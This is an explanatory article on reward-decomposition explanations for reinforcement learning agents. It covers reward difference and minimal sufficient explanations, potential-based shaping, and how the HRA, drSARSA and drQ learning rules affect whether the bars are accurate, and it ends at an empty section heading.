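# Reward breakdowns of single decisions in reinforcement learning, and why they do not show an agent's general preferences

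## What is a reward breakdown, and what makes it local?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. Many agents score each available action and take the one with the highest score. A reward breakdown is a display, usually a bar chart, that splits an action's score into named parts such as progress, fuel and safety. It covers one situation at a time. It can help a person see why the agent acted as it did in that situation, but it is much less helpful for predicting what the agent would do in others.

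Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start with a racing game in which the agent swerves. The agent may have swerved to get closer to the goal, which earns reward, or to avoid an obstacle, since a crash carries a penalty. Someone who sees only the swerve cannot tell which. Seeing the agent's overall number for each action doesn't help, because that number combines progress and crash risk.

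### States, actions and Q-values

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment. For the racing agent, the state is its own position and speed, along with the position of every obstacle. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a reward, a number the designer has assigned to what just happened.

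The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so a move that pays nothing now may still be the best one. Rewards that lie further off usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 takes care of this: a reward that arrives *i* steps after the next one counts for γ^*i* times its face value. With γ = 0.9, ten points on the fifth step count for about 6.56 today. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

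$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy and *r* the reward at each step from the present time *t* onwards. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes when the agent takes *a* in *s* and then follows π.

Designers often build a reward by adding up separate considerations. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the reward function for the video game Dota 2, which sums more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Their own experiments include Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent lands a small craft. Its reward combines a crash penalty, a bonus for a safe landing, penalties for the fuel used by the main and side engines, and "shaping" rewards, which are smaller rewards that guide the agent while it learns. Ordinary training gives the agent only the total,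 without the labeled parts.

Reward decomposition keeps the labels. If *C* is the set of reward components and *R*<sub>c</sub> the reward of kind *c*, then

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^\pi_c(s,a).$$

The second equation follows from the first because expectation is linear, which means the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show the steps in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. They replace each reward in the formula for Q with the sum of its components, swap the sum over time with the sum over components, and take the expectation of each component's stream separately. This gives one Q-value per component. Their derivation uses a policy that picks actions at random, but the same steps work for any policy.

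It does depend on every component Q-value describing the *same* policy, the one the agent as a whole follows. Some learning algorithms don't meet this condition, so their bars can be misleading.

### A bar is a forecast

A small invented example shows what the bars contain. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, crashing loses 20, either event ends the race, and γ is 0.9. If the agent drives straight, it has a one-in-ten chance of hitting an obstacle on the second step, and otherwise reaches the goal on the third. If it swerves, it certainly misses the obstacle but doesn't reach the goal until the fifth step.

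| Action | Goal | Crash | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 7.29 | −1.80 | 5.49 |
| Swerve | 6.56 | 0.00 | 6.56 |

The agent swerves, and the breakdown shows why it does so in this state. Swerving gives up 0.73 points of expected progress but reduces the expected crash penalty by 1.80 points. The totals alone, 6.56 for swerving and 5.49 for the alternative, would not show this, because a similar gap could occur on a clear road where swerving was simply the shorter route.

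Neither action brings any reward on the next step. Every number in the table comes from possible rewards on later steps, reduced because they are delayed and may not happen. The crash bar of −1.80, for example, is a penalty of 20 multiplied by a one-in-ten chance of crashing and a discount factor of 0.9. It does not mean that a small penalty is about to occur. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explained this to participants in their Pacman study. They described the agent as predicting its future total score, which includes the points for the current action and all later actions.

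Part of the harm from a crash is counted in the goal bar for driving straight on. That bar would be 8.10 without the obstacle, but a crash ends the race, so the risk of one lowers the expected progress by 0.81.

The same thing must happen in the example that Erwig, Fern and colleagues used to introduce their method in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent had 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid while lightning struck at random, more often in some places than in others. It gained 2 points for each fruit, and a strike took away 1 point and ended the game. They split the reward into nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. The lightning bar shows only the points the agent is predicted to lose to strikes. Fruit it misses because a strike ended the game lowers the fruit bars instead, so the lightning bar alone understates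 how much a strike reduces the total reward. In the state they examined, moving right scored better than moving down on almost every fruit and also carried less risk of lightning. It was harder to see from the bars why moving right scored better than moving up, so they computed the differences between two actions directly.

The forecast assumes that the agent keeps acting as it usually does, so the bars also depend on its skill. A clumsy driver will have a large crash bar on a road where a better driver has almost none, even if both were trained with the same reward function.

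### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes how an agent behaves across the states it may encounter, for instance through a set of rules or a selection of video clips. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) report the same division for machine learning in general, where a local explanation concerns the prediction for one data point and a global one concerns the whole model. Septon and colleagues state that a local explanation can give rich detail about a single decision but provides no information about behaviour in other contexts.

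A reward breakdown is local because each bar is a value of *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*), which depends on the state *s*, so every bar may change if the agent is in another state. A Q-value can cover an entire game, but only from one starting point, and it combines the results of all later decisions into one expected sum per component. A reader cannot tell from the swerve's value of 6.56 what the agent would do if a second obstacle appeared on the fourth step.

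Surveys disagree about how to classify reward breakdowns, possibly because the reward function is the same in every state. Milani and colleagues group them with explanations that draw on the learning process and the structure of the task, separate from those that identify what mattered for a single action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups them with explanations of single actions. The second classification better fits what a user sees, which is always a chart for a particular state.

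Although a reward breakdown covers only one state, its bars show the component values that an agent with decomposed rewards actually adds up to choose its action there. Septon and colleagues contrast this with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that are important to a decision. Researchers usually compute these maps after training, and the maps may not reflect what the agent learned.

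### Three meanings of "the agent prefers X to Y"

The claim that an agent prefers progress to safety could be about the reward function, the state on the screen or the agent's behavior in general, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another. Someone who sees a tall goal bar and a short crash bar will be tempted to make this claim.

A *reward weight* is the fixed number of points the reward function assigns to each event of a given kind. In the invented race, a crash subtracts 20 points and reaching the goal adds 10, so safety has more weight than reaching the goal.

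The *value at stake* is how much future reward of a given kind the agent expects in a particular state. If the racing agent drives straight on, it has 7.29 points at stake in the goal and 1.80 in a crash, so progress counts for more in this state, even though the weights have not changed. The amount at stake in a crash would be zero on an empty road and close to the full 20 points with a wall directly ahead.

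A *behavioural tendency* is what the agent usually does, across the states it meets, when two goals conflict. In the state above, the agent gave up progress for safety. If the chance of a crash had been one in fifty, the total for driving straight on would have been 7.58, and the agent would have accepted the risk. With these numbers, the agent chooses safety once the chance of a crash exceeds about 6 per cent. Whether it "usually puts safety first" therefore depends on how often it meets a risk above that level, and neither the reward weights nor a single chart shows this.

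The gap between these meanings has caused practical trouble in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts. Septon and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill, which temporarily turns the ghosts blue and edible. Eating blue ghosts in succession earned 20, 40, 80 and 160 points, and dying subtracted 10. One of their agents, trained on these values unchanged, concentrated very strongly on normal pills. Each was worth less than anything else in the maze, but there were a huge number of them and few power pills or ghosts. The researchers could not infer the agent's preferences from the reward values, so they watched each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games before deciding what it preferred.

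For the agents in their other test, a simulated highway, they took the preferences from the table of rewards. The agent they named the Good Citizen received 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, and they described its priorities in that order. "Preference" is therefore based on reward weights in one half of the paper and on observed values and behaviour in the other. This is reasonable where the two agree, but "participants identified the agent's preferences" is not quite the same claim in both halves.

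van Seijen and colleagues met a case in which behaviour changed in the middle of a level while the weights stayed put. An early version of their Ms. Pac-Man agent multiplied its values by 10 for an ordinary pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. The agent improved until it scored about 10,000 points and then began to get worse. When the researchers looked at its games, they found that it had difficulty finishing levels. Once only a few pellets remained on the screen, the values for avoiding ghosts swamped the values for eating. No weight had changed, but there was less and less left to gain from pellets. (The values in that system are forecasts for a player who moves at random, not for the agent's own policy, but the agent adds them up in the same way.) The researchers' remedy was to rescale the combined values for scoring points to between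 0 and 1 and to cut the ghost multiplier to −10.

Someone who saw only one chart would have thought the agent was focused on pellets if the chart came from the start of a level, or on escape if it came from the end. Both charts could have been correct for the moments they described.

### From better learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards in this way to make agents easier to build and train. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a central arbitrator a Q-value for every possible action, and the arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. A subagent can sometimes ignore most of the state and many of the actions, which makes its problem much smaller.

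van Seijen and colleagues pursued the same saving with neural networks. Their final Ms. Pac-Man agent learned close to 1,800 separate value functions and scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method they cite. They point out that one can split a reward function in infinitely many ways, and they recommend a split in which only a few features of the state affect each part. That is advice about learning. Their agent has a separate component for every object in the maze, pellets included, which suits the purpose well and would make a hopeless bar chart.

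In 2018, Erwig and colleagues began using the split for explanation. They applied it to adaptive programs, which are ordinary programs in which the programmer leaves certain choices open for reinforcement learning to settle. The programmer had to label every reward with a type that means something to a person, and they observed that the learning problem was then identical to the one Russell and Zimdars had described fifteen years earlier, with "reward type" in place of "subagent". Erwig and colleagues added the requirement that the parts be readable, the reward difference explanation, which compares two actions, and a shortened form of that explanation.

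Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the idea to standard reinforcement learning agents in 2019 and noted that earlier work had decomposed rewards to speed up learning. Explaining decisions requires a stricter standard, because each component value that a person reads from the bars has to be right. If the only goal is good play, individual values can be wrong as long as their sum leads to good actions.

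Few methods for explaining single actions use reward decomposition. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 176 works that explain an agent's policy, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. Most of the 90 point to features of the state, often with saliency maps. Thirty-one explain an action by its expected outcome. Ten of these express the outcome as reward, and eight of the ten use reward decomposition.

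Both uses of the split have continued since then. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, splits a robot's summed reward to make learning easier, and lets each component's Q-value depend only on the parts of the action that affect that component. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the reward for explanation. Given the reward function's code and a brief description of the system, the model writes new code that returns one value per component, along with a short name for each. A person still has to check that each name fits its reward term, since viewers rely on the names to read the bars.

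## What does a reward breakdown tell you about one action?

Suppose a delivery robot has two ways to get a parcel to the same door. Its designer has split the reward into six components, and the table gives the Q-value of each component for both actions.

| Component | Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Progress | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Comfort | 7 | 4 | +3 |
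| Speed | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Fuel | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Damage | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | +2 |

The robot takes action 1 because its total is 51, while action 2's is 49. The arrival component doesn't affect this choice because it is 40 for both actions, so the robot expects to arrive whichever one it takes. Without that component, the totals would be 11 and 9, and the robot would make the same choice by the same margin. Anyone who looks only at the bars for action 1 may wrongly conclude that the robot chose it in order to arrive, because the arrival bar is more than three times as tall as the next one.

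A tall bar means that the predicted future reward of that kind is large in this state. A component affects the choice only if its bars differ between the actions.

### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation, or RDX, is the list of those differences. For each component *c* it subtracts the Q-value of one action from that of the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

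The differences add up to the gap between the totals, which is 2 for the robot. A positive difference is a reason for the first action, and a negative one is a reason for the second. The robot's largest difference is in fuel, even though the fuel bar for action 1 is less than a quarter as long as the arrival bar. The fuel difference counts against the action the robot took.

Saulières writes that, once the reward is split into readable types, it is enough to look at the type the agent seeks to maximise. This works for the differences between actions, but someone who applied it to the bars of action 1 would pick out the arrival reward.

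Trained agents produce the same pattern. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports Q-values for an agent that plays Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing animal. The reward has a gopher component and a ground component. Moving left has Q-values of 0.882 for gopher and 0.683 for ground, and moving left while pressing the fire button has 0.486 and 0.730. The ground component makes up more than two fifths of the total for moving left, but its difference is −0.047, slightly in favour of the other action. The whole advantage of moving left comes from the gopher component, where the difference is 0.396.

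*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows one bar per component for each action, so a viewer has to subtract one action's bars from another's by eye. This is easy with two components but much harder with nine. Erwig and colleagues sorted the differences by size for their fruit-collecting agent.

### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

An RDX with many components can still be hard to understand. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, reduces it to the few differences that are enough to explain the choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues define it in two parts: the reasons for the chosen action and the reasons against it.

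The calculation starts with the total disadvantage *d* of the chosen action, which is the size of all its negative differences added together. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than *d*:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|,\qquad \text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

For the robot, *d* is 6 + 1 = 7. To find MSX⁺, we add the positive differences, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 7. Progress alone gives only 5, but progress and comfort together give 8, so MSX⁺ is {progress, comfort}. The extra point for speed isn't needed.

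MSX⁻ answers a natural follow-up question, which is why the explanation needs both of those reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the just-insufficient advantage *v* as the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ with the smallest one left out. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs it:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c,\qquad \text{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

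Here *v* is 8 − 3 = 5. The fuel disadvantage of 6 is greater than *v* by itself, so MSX⁻ is {fuel}. Without the comfort advantage, the progress advantage of 5 would not outweigh the extra fuel. Action 1 scores higher because its gains in progress and comfort are together worth more than the additional fuel it burns.

Where several sets are equally small, the definition prefers the one with the larger sum. If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both parts as empty, which means that the chosen action is better in every respect. (Read strictly, the formula would still ask for one reason, because an empty set adds up to zero and zero is not more than zero.)

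The fruit-collecting agent shows how much this can shorten an explanation. When Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with moving up, four components counted against moving right, totaling −0.20. Three fruits, totaling 0.22, were enough to outweigh them. When they compared moving right with moving left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. They then computed the explanation for every pair of actions under an optimal policy. With nine reward types, each explanation could have contained up to eight reasons, but the vast majority contained one.

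Khan, Poupart and Black published an earlier, stricter version of the idea in 2009. Its explanations had to prove that the chosen action was better than all the others at once, and it assumed the worst possible value for anything left out. Both requirements make the list longer. The later definition compares two actions at a time and uses the values the agent predicts.

Action 1 has a higher expected damage penalty than action 2, but the MSX omits this because one point of damage is too small to change which action has the higher total. The robot's owner might still want to know about it. "Sufficient" here means enough to prove which total is higher, and a component that is irrelevant to that proof can still matter a great deal to a person.

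The result also depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the designer had combined progress and fuel into one component named "driving". Its difference would be 5 − 6 = −1, the total disadvantage would fall to 2, and comfort alone would outweigh it. The robot and its choice would be the same, but the explanation would change from "progress and comfort, despite the fuel" to "comfort". MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the lander task that reports its reward in four parts, puts all the shaping rewards in one part and combines crashing and landing in another. An RDX built on those four parts could not show a gain in speed control that a loss in position had cancelled.

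### Why the lander fired its engine

Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the lander's reward more finely, into eight components. They split the shaping reward into parts for the craft's tilt, its legs' contact with the ground, its distance from the landing pad and its speed. Two of the three agents they trained learned to land consistently.

They then looked at a state near the landing pad where one of these agents preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The MSX consisted mostly of the speed and distance shaping rewards, although they had expected avoiding a crash to be the main concern. The reward for the actual task had hardly any influence. They found the same at other decision points and concluded that shaping almost entirely governed both successful agents. They said practitioners need to know this, since the goal is to do well on the task itself.

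The crash difference is probably small because the two actions are compared for only one step. A Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy afterwards. In plangym, a software library with a faster variant of the simulator, one step lasts a fiftieth of a second. An agent that lands reliably can probably do nothing for that long and still land, so the crash bars for the two actions should be almost equal even though the penalty for a crash is 100 points. As with the delivery robot's arrival bar, the difference may be small because the agent has learned to avoid crashes very well.

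An MSX also ranks differences only against one another, so a shaping difference of one point will dominate a crash difference of a tenth of a point. This does not explain why shaping would differ between the actions at all, because the best-known form of shaping would not differ between them.

### Shaping that cancels out

Careless reward shaping can lead an agent away from its task. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simpler numerical example, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then earn 1 point in total, so without discounting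 the agent does better by repeating them forever than by going to the goal.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns the shaping reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

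They prove that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Any other form of added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof matters for reading a breakdown because it fixes the size of the shaping bar. Take any path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots$$

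The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the next one subtracts it. Later terms cancel the same way, so after *T* steps only γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The term for the last state shrinks towards zero on an endless path if the potential is bounded, and designers can set it to zero where an episode ends. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the agent's current state, so its next action cannot change it.

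If shaping is a separate component, its Q-value is therefore −Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s*. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, including a bad one. In a state with a potential of −50, the shaping bar would be +50 both for firing the engine and for doing nothing. It could easily be the tallest bar on the chart, but it would contribute zero to the RDX. The same is true of separate tilt, speed, distance and leg-contact bars, as long as each has its own potential.

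A real difference between shaping bars therefore means that at least one condition of the proof does not hold. When the bars are learned, a difference may also come from estimation error.

### Where a shaping difference comes from

The lander's shaping reward is close to the exact form but leaves out the discount factor γ. In plangym's code, the potential is −100 times the sum of the distance from the pad, the speed and the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground. The shaping reward for each step is the new potential minus the old one.

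Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split exact shaping in a way that shows what is missing:

$$F(s,s')=\underbrace{\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{\text{progress}}+\underbrace{(\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s')}_{\text{per-step term}}$$

The lander gets only the progress part. Suppose an agent at potential 0 can reach a place with potential 10 in one step or in two, and then stays there forever, with γ = 0.9. With exact shaping, the agent gets 9 points on arrival by the quick route and loses 1 point on every later step. The discounted losses add up to exactly 9, so the total is zero, as it is for the slow route. With the progress part alone, the quick route is worth 10 and the slow route 9, so the RDX contains a shaping difference of 1 in favour of arriving early.

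On an endless path, the Q-value of shaping without the discount is

$$Q_{\text{shaping}}(s,a)=-\Phi(s)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\Phi(s_{t+i+1})\right].$$

The second term depends on the action. It is higher for actions after which the agent spends more of its time in states with high potential, which for the lander means close to the pad, slow and upright. Juozapaitis and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the factor 1 − γ is only 0.01, but the potentials are large. At a potential of −50, the lander loses half a point per step compared with exact shaping, which is more than the 0.3 points it loses for each step it fires the main engine.

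Such a difference is part of what the agent learned to maximise, though the designer may not have intended it. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the γ in the shaping reward must be the same discount factor that the agent uses when it learns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that its added rewards preserve the best policy, because they do not enforce the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation.

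The cancellation also depends on how the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one, so the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent keeps an amount that depends on where it finished, and this can change which policy is best.

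They apply the same rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not, and accept a small remainder. With 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the remainder is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

The lander's last step follows neither rule. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes the 100 points for crashing or landing as an additional reward, but in plangym's code they replace everything else the final step would have earned. The lander therefore keeps the potential it had one step earlier. A lander resting upright in the middle of the pad has a potential of +20. One about to hit the ground at a distance of 0.3 and a speed of 0.3, in the simulator's units, has a potential of −60. The 80-point difference, before discounting, goes into the distance, speed and leg-contact components.

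Part of the reward difference between a good landing and a crash thus appears under "speed" and "distance". If the simulator that Juozapaitis and colleagues modified calculated rewards the same way, then a large speed difference in their MSX does not show that the agent valued low speed *instead of* a safe landing. The two overlap in the reward, although the names of the bars make them look separate.

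**Estimation error.** The proof concerns true Q-values, but the bars on a chart are usually a neural network's estimates of them. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a guarantee about the best policy doesn't by itself describe how a deep learning system will behave in practice. Small relative errors are enough to mislead, because exact shaping can add a large equal amount to every action. If the true shaping bar is 50 for both actions and the network's estimates are off by 2 per cent in opposite directions, the RDX shows a false difference of 2 points, which is as large as the delivery robot's entire margin.

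Errors early in training can also consistently favour one action. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava, using exact shaping and negative potentials. A step into the lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps to zero and the step earns a positive shaping reward. With a potential based on straight-line distance, that reward is about 0.5 halfway along the route, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, but an agent has to learn this. The straight-line potential caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. These agents had no reward breakdowns, but a learned shaping bar at that stage could well have been higher for stepping into the lava than for stepping towards the goal.

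*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why shaping matters mostly during learning. It proves that an agent with exact shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start out equal to the potentials. Exact shaping is therefore equivalent to a different starting guess, whose effect fades with experience in the simple setting of the proof.

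Someone with access to the simulator can check whether a shaping difference is real. They can start from the same state many times, take each action, let the agent continue as usual and average the discounted shaping rewards for each action. If the actions have matching averages but different bars, the network is wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared their agents' bars with exact values only in a small grid world. The lander's standard reward function should produce some shaping difference, but their result does not show how much of the difference was real.

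Adding up the RDX components other than shaping also shows whether shaping changed the decision. If the sum still favours the same action, shaping changed only the size of the margin. If the sum changes sign, the agent chose this action because of shaping, at least given how it will behave afterwards. An agent trained without shaping might have behaved differently from then on, and the breakdown cannot show how.

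### What the comparison establishes

If its bars are accurate, a breakdown shows what the agent gave up and what it gained in one choice. The delivery robot accepted 7 more points of fuel and damage penalties in return for 9 points of progress, comfort and speed. The breakdown also shows how close the decision was, in this case 2 points. If the designer raised the fuel penalty by more than a third and the robot's later behaviour stayed the same, the fuel difference would grow from 6 to more than 8 and action 2 would score higher.

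Action 2, the runner-up, is better on fuel and damage, and these advantages are just as informative. A person who thinks the robot burns too much fuel can see what it would have given up to save fuel here. They would need a separate comparison for a third action, since the reasons can differ between alternatives. For example, three fruits explained why the fruit-collecting agent moved right rather than up, while a single fruit explained why it moved right rather than left.

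A breakdown does not show why the agent expects these amounts. The robot predicts 9 points of fuel cost for action 1, perhaps because the route goes uphill, the parcel is heavy or the battery is cold. It might even rely on something irrelevant, such as a pavement colour that happened to go with steep streets during training. The bars would look the same in each case. Finding which features of the state led to a forecast takes a different kind of method, and *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) puts decomposed rewards and feature importance in different groups of techniques. Milani and colleagues think reward-based explanations can help laypeople understand how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but that people need further explanatory steps before they can act on these explanations. For example, an engineer who wanted to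 correct the robot's fuel forecast would have to find out whether it came from the hill or the pavement.

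## When does the breakdown describe the agent correctly?

The delivery robot's fuel bar of −9 for action 1 can be correct in two senses. The robot may have used that number when it chose, and it may lose 9 points to fuel, on average after discounting, if it takes action 1 and then carries on as usual. Either can be true without the other. If the robot's motor has worn since training, the robot will still use −9 to choose but will lose 14 points to fuel. An engineer could also fit a separate model that predicts fuel use almost perfectly, but the robot would not use that model to choose.

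Whether the values in a breakdown determine an agent's choice depends on how the agent picks actions. They do if it adds up its component Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. *Strategy Masking* (2025) hides some of these components when the agent chooses, which can change its action without retraining. For instance, if the delivery robot's progress component were hidden, the totals would be 39 and 42, and the robot would take action 2.

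Whether the bars forecast correctly depends on how the agent learned them, and this is where most of the trouble lies.

### Three ways to look one step ahead

An agent doesn't wait until the end of a game to correct its Q-values. After each step, it moves the old value of every component part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

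Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, *s′* is the next state, and *a′* is the action the update assumes the agent will take there. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods that differ only in *a′*. HRA is the hybrid reward architecture that van Seijen and colleagues built for Ms. Pac-Man. The "dr" in the other two names stands for "decomposed reward". Sarsa is an older algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.

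| Method | Assumed next action *a′* | Policy that the bars describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for this component alone | A different one for each bar |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes next, random exploration included | The agent's policy during training |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all components | The agent's policy once exploration stops |

The HRA and drQ rules have almost the same formula. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) shows HRA's rule next to that of RD², a 2020 method that looks ahead in the same way as drQ. The two formulas differ only in whether the agent maximises each component separately or maximises their sum.

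A small invented case shows how much this matters. An agent stands between a gold bar worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. It can take either in one step, which ends the game, or it can wait. The discount factor is 0.9, and the drSARSA agent makes one move in ten at random. After enough training, the bars for waiting are:

| Method | Gold | Treasure | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
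| drSARSA | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| drQ | 0.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Taking the treasure at once scores 15 under all three methods, so the drSARSA and drQ agents take it. The HRA agent waits, because its bars for waiting, 9 for gold and 13.5 for treasure, add up to more than 15. The gold bar is calculated as if the agent will take the gold next, and the treasure bar as if it will take the treasure next, but it can't do both. The numbers are the same one step later, so it keeps waiting until the game runs out. The HRA agent does act on these bars, but under the policy it follows, waiting earns neither gold nor treasure.

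### Why HRA promises too much

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. With two goals worth *r*₁ and *r*₂, the agent waits forever if γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) is greater than either goal on its own, which in the invented case means any discount factor above 0.6. Adding randomness to the policy is no cure, because waiting really does have the highest score. The cause is an inequality:

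$$\sum_{c}\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)$$

HRA uses the left-hand side, which uses the best action for each component separately, but the agent can take only one action at a time. The two sides are equal if a single action is best for every component. The more the components conflict, the more HRA overestimates.

Once HRA has learned a component perfectly, that component's bar shows the most reward of that kind that *any* policy could earn after the given action. The true value for the agent's own policy can't be higher. Bars for goals therefore tend to be too tall and bars for penalties too short, so the agent looks both more successful and safer than it is. An RDX is the difference between two such overestimates, so it can be too large or too small.

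van Seijen and colleagues knew that acting on these values would not generally give the best policy. They accepted this because the values are easier to learn, and because two very different sets of Q-values can lead to the same actions. Good play is therefore no evidence that the bars are right.

The discount factor determines how much the inequality harms the agent's play. Laroche and colleagues tested the rule in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits worth 1 point each and two randomly moving ghosts that cost 10 points on contact. With a discount factor of 0.4, the HRA-style agent played almost perfectly. With 0.9, it went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. An agent that used the drQ rule played almost as well as possible at 0.9, and did much better than the HRA-style agent when the researchers added noise to the rewards. A low discount factor reduces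 the problem, but it also makes the agent give very little weight to distant rewards.

The inequality does not apply to van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent, because its values are calculated for a player who moves at random. All the bars therefore describe the same policy, although it isn't the agent's own. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent with such values would avoid crossing a bridge, since a player who moved at random would probably fall off.

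### Bars that include practice mistakes

Sarsa avoids the fault in HRA by updating every component with the action that the whole agent takes. Russell and Zimdars had already found in 2003 that their subagents produced the best overall behaviour if each learned with Sarsa, but not if each used ordinary Q-learning, as HRA does. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this condition for its own version of component-wise Sarsa, in which the agent has to compute its policy, including exploration, from the summed Q-values.

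The remaining problem is exploration. A learning agent makes some random moves to find out what they lead to. Its designer usually switches these off after training, but drSARSA bars still include their effects. In the invented case, the 0.3 points of gold come entirely from the chance that the agent will pick up the gold through a random move. The effect can be larger near danger. Suppose an agent picks one of four directions at random on one move in ten. Each step beside a cliff then has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a fall. If a fall loses the agent 10 points, each such step lowers the cliff bar by about 0.25, although the agent may never fall once exploration is switched off.

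Nearly eliminating exploration during training would not solve this. An RDX also needs accurate values for the action the agent did not choose, and the agent can learn those only by trying that action occasionally.

### What the theorem guarantees

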